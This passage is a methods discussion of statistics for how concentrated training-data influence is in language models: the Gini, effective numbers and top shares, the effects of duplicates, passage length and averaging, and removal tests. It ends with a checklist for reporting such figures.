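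Ruis and colleagues concluded that their models answer reasoning questions by drawing on many documents that demonstrate a procedure. But they note that the models might instead rely on highly influential documents that are so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens contained none for any of the 60 reasoning questions.

They give three reasons for thinking this less likely. First, the top documents were clearly relevant to the questions, and although the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps, those answers were not highly influential. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, for example, they found such answers outside the top 500 documents. Second, documents' scores were strongly correlated between questions of the same type. Third, the results did not hold for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They also think it implausible that a model would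 need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

The first reason is the most persuasive because it concerns the kind of documents retrieval would depend on. The other two show that the scanned documents carry information about procedures, but that would be true even if the scan missed a few more influential documents.

Missed documents are probably a bigger problem for the factual questions. At any given rank, influence varied much more across factual questions than across reasoning questions, especially in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that whether the sample contained the most influential documents depended more on chance for the factual questions. The scan may therefore understate how concentrated influence is for facts, which is another reason to distrust the finding that the larger model's influence was more concentrated for reasoning.

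A targeted search can find some of the missing documents, but adding them to a random scan without weighting would exaggerate their share. If the random scan covers one document in 200, each of its documents gets a weight of 200, and each document from the search gets a weight of 1. With weights w, the estimated effective number for the whole training set is (Σws)²/Σws². In the example, a search that found all ten strong documents would bring the estimate back to 40. Documents that the search finds must be left out of the random part so that they aren't counted twice.

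### Copies of the same text

Suppose the top document in the running example, with its score of 40, is really four copies of one text that score 10 each. Counting the copies separately raises the order-2 effective number from 4.39 to 9.26, halves the top document's share to 20 percent, and lowers the Gini from 0.53 to 0.33, even though the model and the text it learned from are the same.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* measured how near-copies spread influence in a real model. The training set contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 more in five versions each, consisting of the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced at random. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of the records. They then measured each record's self-influence, which is how much training on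 the record lowers the model's loss on it.

| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of generated answer to true answer (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Self-influence was almost three times lower for records with near-copies than for records without them, because on average two of a record's four near-copies were in the training data whether or not the record itself was. For one such record, the five largest influences came from the record and its four near-copies. The model still reproduced the answers in records with near-copies about five times as closely as those in other records, so someone looking only at single records would conclude that the model depended less on the texts it had memorised best.

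The same pattern appeared in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without any planted copies. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-identical image in the set had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

Grouping the copies before computing the statistic solves part of the problem, but there are two ways to score a group. One is to add the copies' scores, and the other is to keep a single copy. The right choice depends partly on how the attribution method treats copies. An influence function gives identical texts identical scores, because their gradients are the same, so four copies might score 40 each instead of 10. The order-2 effective number for the running example is then:

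| Score of each of the four copies | Copies counted separately | Scores added | One copy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.26 | 4.39 | 6.28 |
| 40 | 6.84 | 1.84 | 4.39 |

Adding the scores of all copies of a text measures how much of the estimated influence comes from that text, whereas keeping one copy estimates how much one more copy of each text would matter. The sum is usually the relevant measure for tracing or filtering a harmful text, though it may be a poor estimate of what removing every copy would do.

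The result also depends on how duplicates are grouped. Exact matching would miss all the near-copies in the experiment above, since they differ by a token, while a loose rule could merge different articles about the same event. A scan also finds only some of the copies. If a text occurs four times in the training data, a scan of one document in 200 will rarely contain more than one copy. Counting them all requires searching the whole training set for the text.

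### Passages, books and websites

Passage length can also change the result. Ruis and colleagues used 512 tokens because longer passages usually cover several topics and are hard to interpret. Splitting every passage in half doubles the order-2 effective number only if both halves have equal influence. If one half has 80 percent of each passage's influence, the number in the running example rises only from 4.39 to 6.45, and if one half has all of it, the number doesn't change. There is no fixed conversion between results for different passage lengths, so two scans are comparable only if their text is split the same way.

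Joining passages from the same book or website has the opposite effect. It can lower the order-2 effective number but never raise it, because the square of a sum of non-negative scores is at least the sum of their squares. If the second, third and fourth documents in the running example come from one website, adding their scores lowers the number to 3.05. It would be sensible to group by website when deciding which publishers to pay and by passage when deciding what to read.

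Large sources hold a large share of the influence partly because they supply a lot of text. If every passage counted equally, a website with 30 percent of the scanned passages would hold 30 percent of the influence, so a source's share of the influence needs to be compared with its share of the text. Ruis and colleagues made a similar comparison for the highest-ranked documents and found that, for reasoning questions, documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among them as in a random sample of the training data.

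### Averaging over queries

Suppose one query depends entirely on document A and another entirely on document B. Each query has an effective number of 1. If we average the two lists of shares before computing the effective number, A and B hold half each, and the result is 2. Both answers are correct, but the first measures how concentrated influence is within each query, and the second measures how concentrated it is across the two queries combined.

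Computing the statistic for each query and then summarising the results shows whether single outputs typically depend on a few documents. For a broad trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, we instead average each document's scores across outputs before computing the statistic. If we measure the trait as the average log-probability of many outputs, a document's influence on the trait is exactly the average of its scores for those outputs, because the influence formula is linear. The concentration of these averages shows whether a few documents could account for the trait.

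The two approaches differ more when the queries' influential documents overlap less. If forty queries each had the running example's shares but no documents in common, the effective number after averaging would be 175. If each document had the same share in all forty queries, it would still be 4.39.

In Ruis and colleagues' data, the larger model's document scores were often strongly correlated across questions about slopes, while for factual questions the average correlation was only 0.03. Averaging scores over questions before measuring concentration would therefore probably make influence look far more diffuse for facts than for slopes, even if influence on single answers were equally concentrated for both. Averaging over models would have a similar effect, because the two models' document scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.02.

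Averaging scores also gives more weight to queries with larger totals. If the scores total 0.1 nats for A's query and 0.02 for B's, averaging the scores gives an effective number of 1.38, whereas averaging the shares gives 2. Averaging scores is the right choice if the trait is defined by log-probabilities, and averaging shares is right if every query should count equally.

If we compute concentration for each query and then average, the result depends on which number we average. For two queries with effective numbers of 1 and 99, the mean effective number is 50, but averaging their sums of squared shares and taking the reciprocal gives 1.98. A median and a range over many queries are easier to interpret than either average.

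Averaging exponents across queries also underestimates the average share. Under a pure power law, tail exponents of 1.2 and 1.8 correspond to top 1 percent shares of 46 and 13 percent, which average 30 percent. The average exponent, 1.5, corresponds to a share of only 22 percent. Taleb and Douady show that the error always goes in this direction. Converting each query's exponent to a share before averaging avoids it.

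## Choosing a statistic, checking it and reporting it

The statistics can disagree about which of two lists of scores is more concentrated, even when the lists have the same length, the same total and no negative scores. This happens with the running example and a query in which one document scores 50 and nine others score about 5.56 each, for a total of 100.

| Statistic | Running example | One dominant document | More concentrated |
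|---|---|---|---|
| Top document's share | 40% | 50% | One dominant document |
| Order-2 effective number | 4.39 | 3.60 | One dominant document |
| Order-1 effective number | 6.09 | 6.00 | One dominant document, barely |
| Top three documents' share | 70% | 61% | Running example |
| Gini | 0.53 | 0.40 | Running example |

The higher top score raises the top share and lowers the effective numbers. But the Gini averages the score differences over all pairs of documents, and the other nine documents have identical scores, so 36 of the 45 pairs add nothing to it.

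Researchers who compute only one statistic never see such conflicts. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Winship and Schwartz criticise most sociologists for assuming, without checking, that different measures rank distributions the same way.

### When the statistics must agree

The rankings conflict because the two Lorenz curves cross. The lowest eight documents hold 40 percent of the influence in the running example and 44 percent in the other list, but the lowest nine hold 60 percent and 50 percent. The running example's curve is lower for the first 83 percent of the horizontal axis and higher after that. Jacquemain (2017) explains in *Lorenz curves interpretations of the Bruss-Duerinckx theorem for resource dependent branching processes*, drawing on 1970 work by the economist Atkinson, that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, at least one pair of sensible measures will rank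 the lists in opposite orders.

If one curve lies below the other without crossing it, measures can't conflict as long as they have four basic properties. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* lists them for incomes. For influence scores, they are:

- Only the scores matter, not which document has which score.
- Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing.
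- Duplicating the whole list changes nothing.
- Moving influence from a higher-scoring document to a lower-scoring one, without reversing their order, lowers the measured concentration.

The handbook also gives an example in which two measures disagree about which of two lists of six incomes is more unequal. The lists have the same average, but in the second, $600 has been moved from the poorest person and $500 from the fourth-poorest to the second-poorest. The Gini falls from 0.282 to 0.280, while one of Atkinson's measures, which is more sensitive to the lowest incomes, rises from 0.127 to 0.132.

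The Gini has all four properties. The order-2 effective number doubles when the list is duplicated, so it has them only after you divide it by the number of documents, n. A top share doesn't respond to transfers within the top group or within the rest, so it can be equal for two lists whose Lorenz curves differ, but it can't reverse the curves' ranking.

Comparing two queries should therefore start with plotting their Lorenz curves, or their top-share curves if the differences are near the top. If the curves don't cross, any of these statistics is suitable for ranking the queries.

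### Hurley and Rickard's criteria

When the curves cross, we could try to use general principles to choose the best measure. Hurley and Rickard, whose comparison of fifteen measures is discussed in the section on the Gini, gave their six criteria memorable names.

| Criterion | Required behaviour | Does it suit influence scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Concentration falls when influence moves from a higher-scoring to a lower-scoring document | Yes |
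| Scaling | Multiplying every score by the same number has no effect | Yes, if the report also gives the total |
| Rising Tide | Concentration falls when every score rises by the same amount | Yes, but an error that shifts every score also changes the result |
| Cloning | Duplicating the list has no effect | Only for questions about fractions of documents |
| Bill Gates | Concentration rises as one score becomes very large | Yes |
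| Babies | Concentration rises when documents scoring zero join the list | Not if their number depends on the size of the scan |

Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, all on the World Bank handbook's list, together imply the other three criteria. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that a measure meeting all three also meets Babies. Robin Hood and Scaling also guarantee Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every score and then rescaling to the old total moves each score towards the average, which amounts to a series of Robin Hood transfers.

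Hurley and Rickard's table contains an error. It lists one measure, equal to one over the square root of the order-2 effective number, as satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling but not Rising Tide. The measure does pass Rising Tide in their own test case, where adding 0.5 to each of the numbers 1, 3 and 5 lowers it from 0.657 to 0.637.

In the 2008 preprint, only the Gini met all six criteria. Hurley and Rickard's 2009 journal version adds a second measure, the pq-mean. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) proves that a family of similar measures also meets all six, including √(n/D₂), where D₂ is the order-2 effective number. So D₂/n meets the same criteria as the Gini. But D₂/n is 0.44 for the running example and 0.36 for the list with one dominant document, so it ranks the two in the opposite order from the Gini. The criteria can be used to rule out bad measures,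 but not to decide between these two.

Cloning is the most doubtful criterion for influence scores. It makes sense for measuring what fraction of the documents matter, but a count of contributing documents should double when a second, equally influential set is added. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "arguable" for some applications. They also compute every measure from absolute values, which ignores the signs of the scores.

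### Matching the question to the statistic

Since no principle settles the conflict, the choice has to depend on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Statistic | Running example | One dominant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many documents must someone read to cover half of the influence? | Smallest k with a top-k share of at least 50% | 2 | 1 |
| How many to cover 80 percent? | Smallest k with a top-k share of at least 80% | 4 | 7 |
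| How many equal contributors would be this concentrated? | Order-2 effective number | 4.39 | 3.60 |
| How uneven are the scores overall? | Gini | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| How many influential documents would a larger scan find? | Tail exponent, cut-off and fraction of documents above it | Too few documents to say | Too few documents to say |
| How much do these documents matter at all? | Total and highest score, in nats | 0.1 and 0.04 | 0.1 and 0.05 |

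For a developer investigating a harmful output, the number of documents to read is usually the most useful figure. The order-2 effective number is a good second statistic because documents with a score of zero don't change it and weak ones barely affect it. The Gini coefficient is the least useful for a scan of millions of documents because it depends heavily on how many irrelevant ones the scan includes. If positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the smallest set of documents whose removal reverses the net effect is also worth reporting.

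### Testing whether a few documents are really the cause

All of these statistics describe estimated scores. To find out whether a few documents cause an output, researchers have to remove them, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random documents and retraining.

If removing the top-ranked documents has a larger effect than removing random ones, the ranking contains information, but influence may still be less concentrated than the scores suggest. Checking the concentration requires comparing the sizes of the effects. In the running example, the top three documents hold 70 percent of the influence, the next three hold 20 percent, and three random documents hold 30 percent on average. If scores are additive, removing the top three should have 2.3 times the average effect of removing three at random and 3.5 times the effect of removing the next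 three. If removing the top three had only slightly more effect than removing the next three, the concentration figure would be wrong, even though the ranking could still be right.

Dagli and colleagues tested their STRIDE scores on small models that classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and data on Parkinson's disease. For each test example, they removed the highest-scoring training examples and measured how much the predicted probability of the original class fell. On all three kinds of data, it fell substantially more than when they removed random examples. On the clothing pictures, though, an older gradient-based method called TRAK sometimes did as well as STRIDE or better.

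For language models, Dagli and colleagues used a test that needs less compute. They trained a little further on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples and compared the change in log-probability with the change from random examples. Across four pretrained models, the difference was never more than 0.0125, and in two of the twelve comparisons it went in the wrong direction by the paper's own convention. With the top 50 examples, it was between 0.0005 and 0.0037. According to the scores, about 55 examples hold all of the influence on a typical query, so the top 50 should have had a much larger effect than random examples. The result gives little support to such extreme concentration, but it doesn't refute the scores, because a few extra training steps are a much weaker intervention than retraining.

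Removal tests on language models also provide some evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical phenomena. Among sentences that a filter had not identified as containing the phenomenon, removing the most influential ones lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

### When removal has little effect

A removal test can give a weak result even when the scores are right, because other documents may teach the model the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues' evaluation gives an idea of how common this is. For each fact that a model had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common, and then retrained the model.

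For the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The retrained model lost 261 facts, roughly 40 percent of those the original model had learned, but it also got some new ones right because the removal had eliminated competing wrong answers. For example, it could correctly answer that Prague is the capital of the Czech Republic once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

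The facts that survived may have come from sentences that the filter missed, or from patterns spread over many documents. Sindlinger and colleagues chose facts and grammatical phenomena because they seemed to depend on specific examples, but still concluded that "interactions across examples play a considerable role". The influence scores for facts also suggest this. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, on average only 19 percent mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned just one.

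Removing larger and larger groups can help separate the two explanations. If removing the top 100 documents has little effect but removing the top 1,000 has far more than ten times as much, the first 100 probably had substitutes further down the ranking. If the effect never rises much above that of random removal, the scores are probably wrong.

### Variation between training runs

Each of these comparisons needs more than one retrained model, because training is random and influence scores also vary between runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two ways that differed only in the order of two images of the digit 1. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

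They also give a hypothetical case in which randomness makes it unclear which of two harmful training examples matters more. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent. Removing the second raises it by 1 percent, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while someone who can train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

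To measure how stable the scores are, Panda and colleagues select the most influential examples in each run and calculate the Jaccard similarity between the selections, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The similarity was low for influence functions and two other common methods when only the order of the data changed.

A concentration figure can stay the same across runs even when the documents behind it change. Suppose a second run of the running example gives the same ten scores, but the top two documents swap places. Both runs have a top share of 40 percent and an order-2 effective number of 4.39. The Jaccard similarity between the runs is 0 for the top document and 1 for the top two. Averaging the scores over the two runs gives each of those two documents a score of 30, which lowers the top share to 30 percent and raises the effective number to 4.81.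 If the ten scores were shuffled among the documents at random in every run, each run would still give 4.39, but the effective number of the averaged scores would approach 10 as the number of runs grew.

Researchers should report the range of the statistic over several training runs, its value when computed from scores averaged over those runs, and how much the top groups of documents overlap between runs. Repeating the training is usually too expensive for a large pretrained model, but training a smaller model several times on the same data would at least show roughly how wide the range might be.

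Panda and colleagues' own remedy is to score an example by how easily someone could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. In their experiments, this score is more consistent between runs. But it measures an effect relative to the random variation between runs, so an example's share of the total score is not its share of a change in log-probability.

### What to report

A concentration figure needs seven pieces of information to be interpretable:

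1. **Documents counted:** how many, how long each one is, and what happened to duplicates and spurious matches.
2. **Negative scores:** whether the researchers dropped them, set them to zero, used absolute values or kept them.
3. **Total:** what the shares are shares of.
4. **Formula and convention:** for example, whether the Gini uses n or n − 1, the order of an effective number, or which of the three power-law exponents a number refers to.
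5. **Scan size:** how many documents the researchers scored, how they chose them, and what fraction of the training data they make up.
6. **Uncertainty:** how much the figure varies across samples of documents, queries and training runs.
7. **Absolute size:** the total and the highest score in nats, and the information content of the output.

For the running example, a report could read: "We scored ten passages for one query and one training run, and all the scores were positive. The scores total 0.1 nats, with 40 percent from the top passage and 70 percent from the top three. The order-2 effective number is 4.39."

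Dagli and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.12 and a top 10 percent share of 18 percent for a model fine-tuned on the SafeRLHF dataset. Filling in the list for this result shows which details are missing.

| Item | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Documents counted | 251,963 examples, but the Gini and top share can't cover all of them, as earlier sections showed |
| Negative scores | None, because the method allows only non-negative scores for language models |
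| Total | Unclear, because it is unclear which examples count |
| Formula and convention | Definitions in an appendix, which don't fit the published values |
| Scan size | The whole fine-tuning dataset |
| Uncertainty | 500 queries, but no range over queries or training runs for either figure |
| Absolute size | No total or highest score alongside the shares |

The method may add another gap. STRIDE calculates scores from the model's responses to subsets of the training data, and the paper lists only five subsets for SafeRLHF, compared with 100 for each of the other fine-tuning datasets. The paper uses the same symbol for the subsets in its accuracy tests, so the scores may be based on more than five. If there were only five, the data can't determine how concentrated the influence is, because a list with at most five non-zero scores always fits the five measurements exactly as well as the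 optimal list the method found, with the same penalty. The method's list had 80,672 non-zero scores for the median query.
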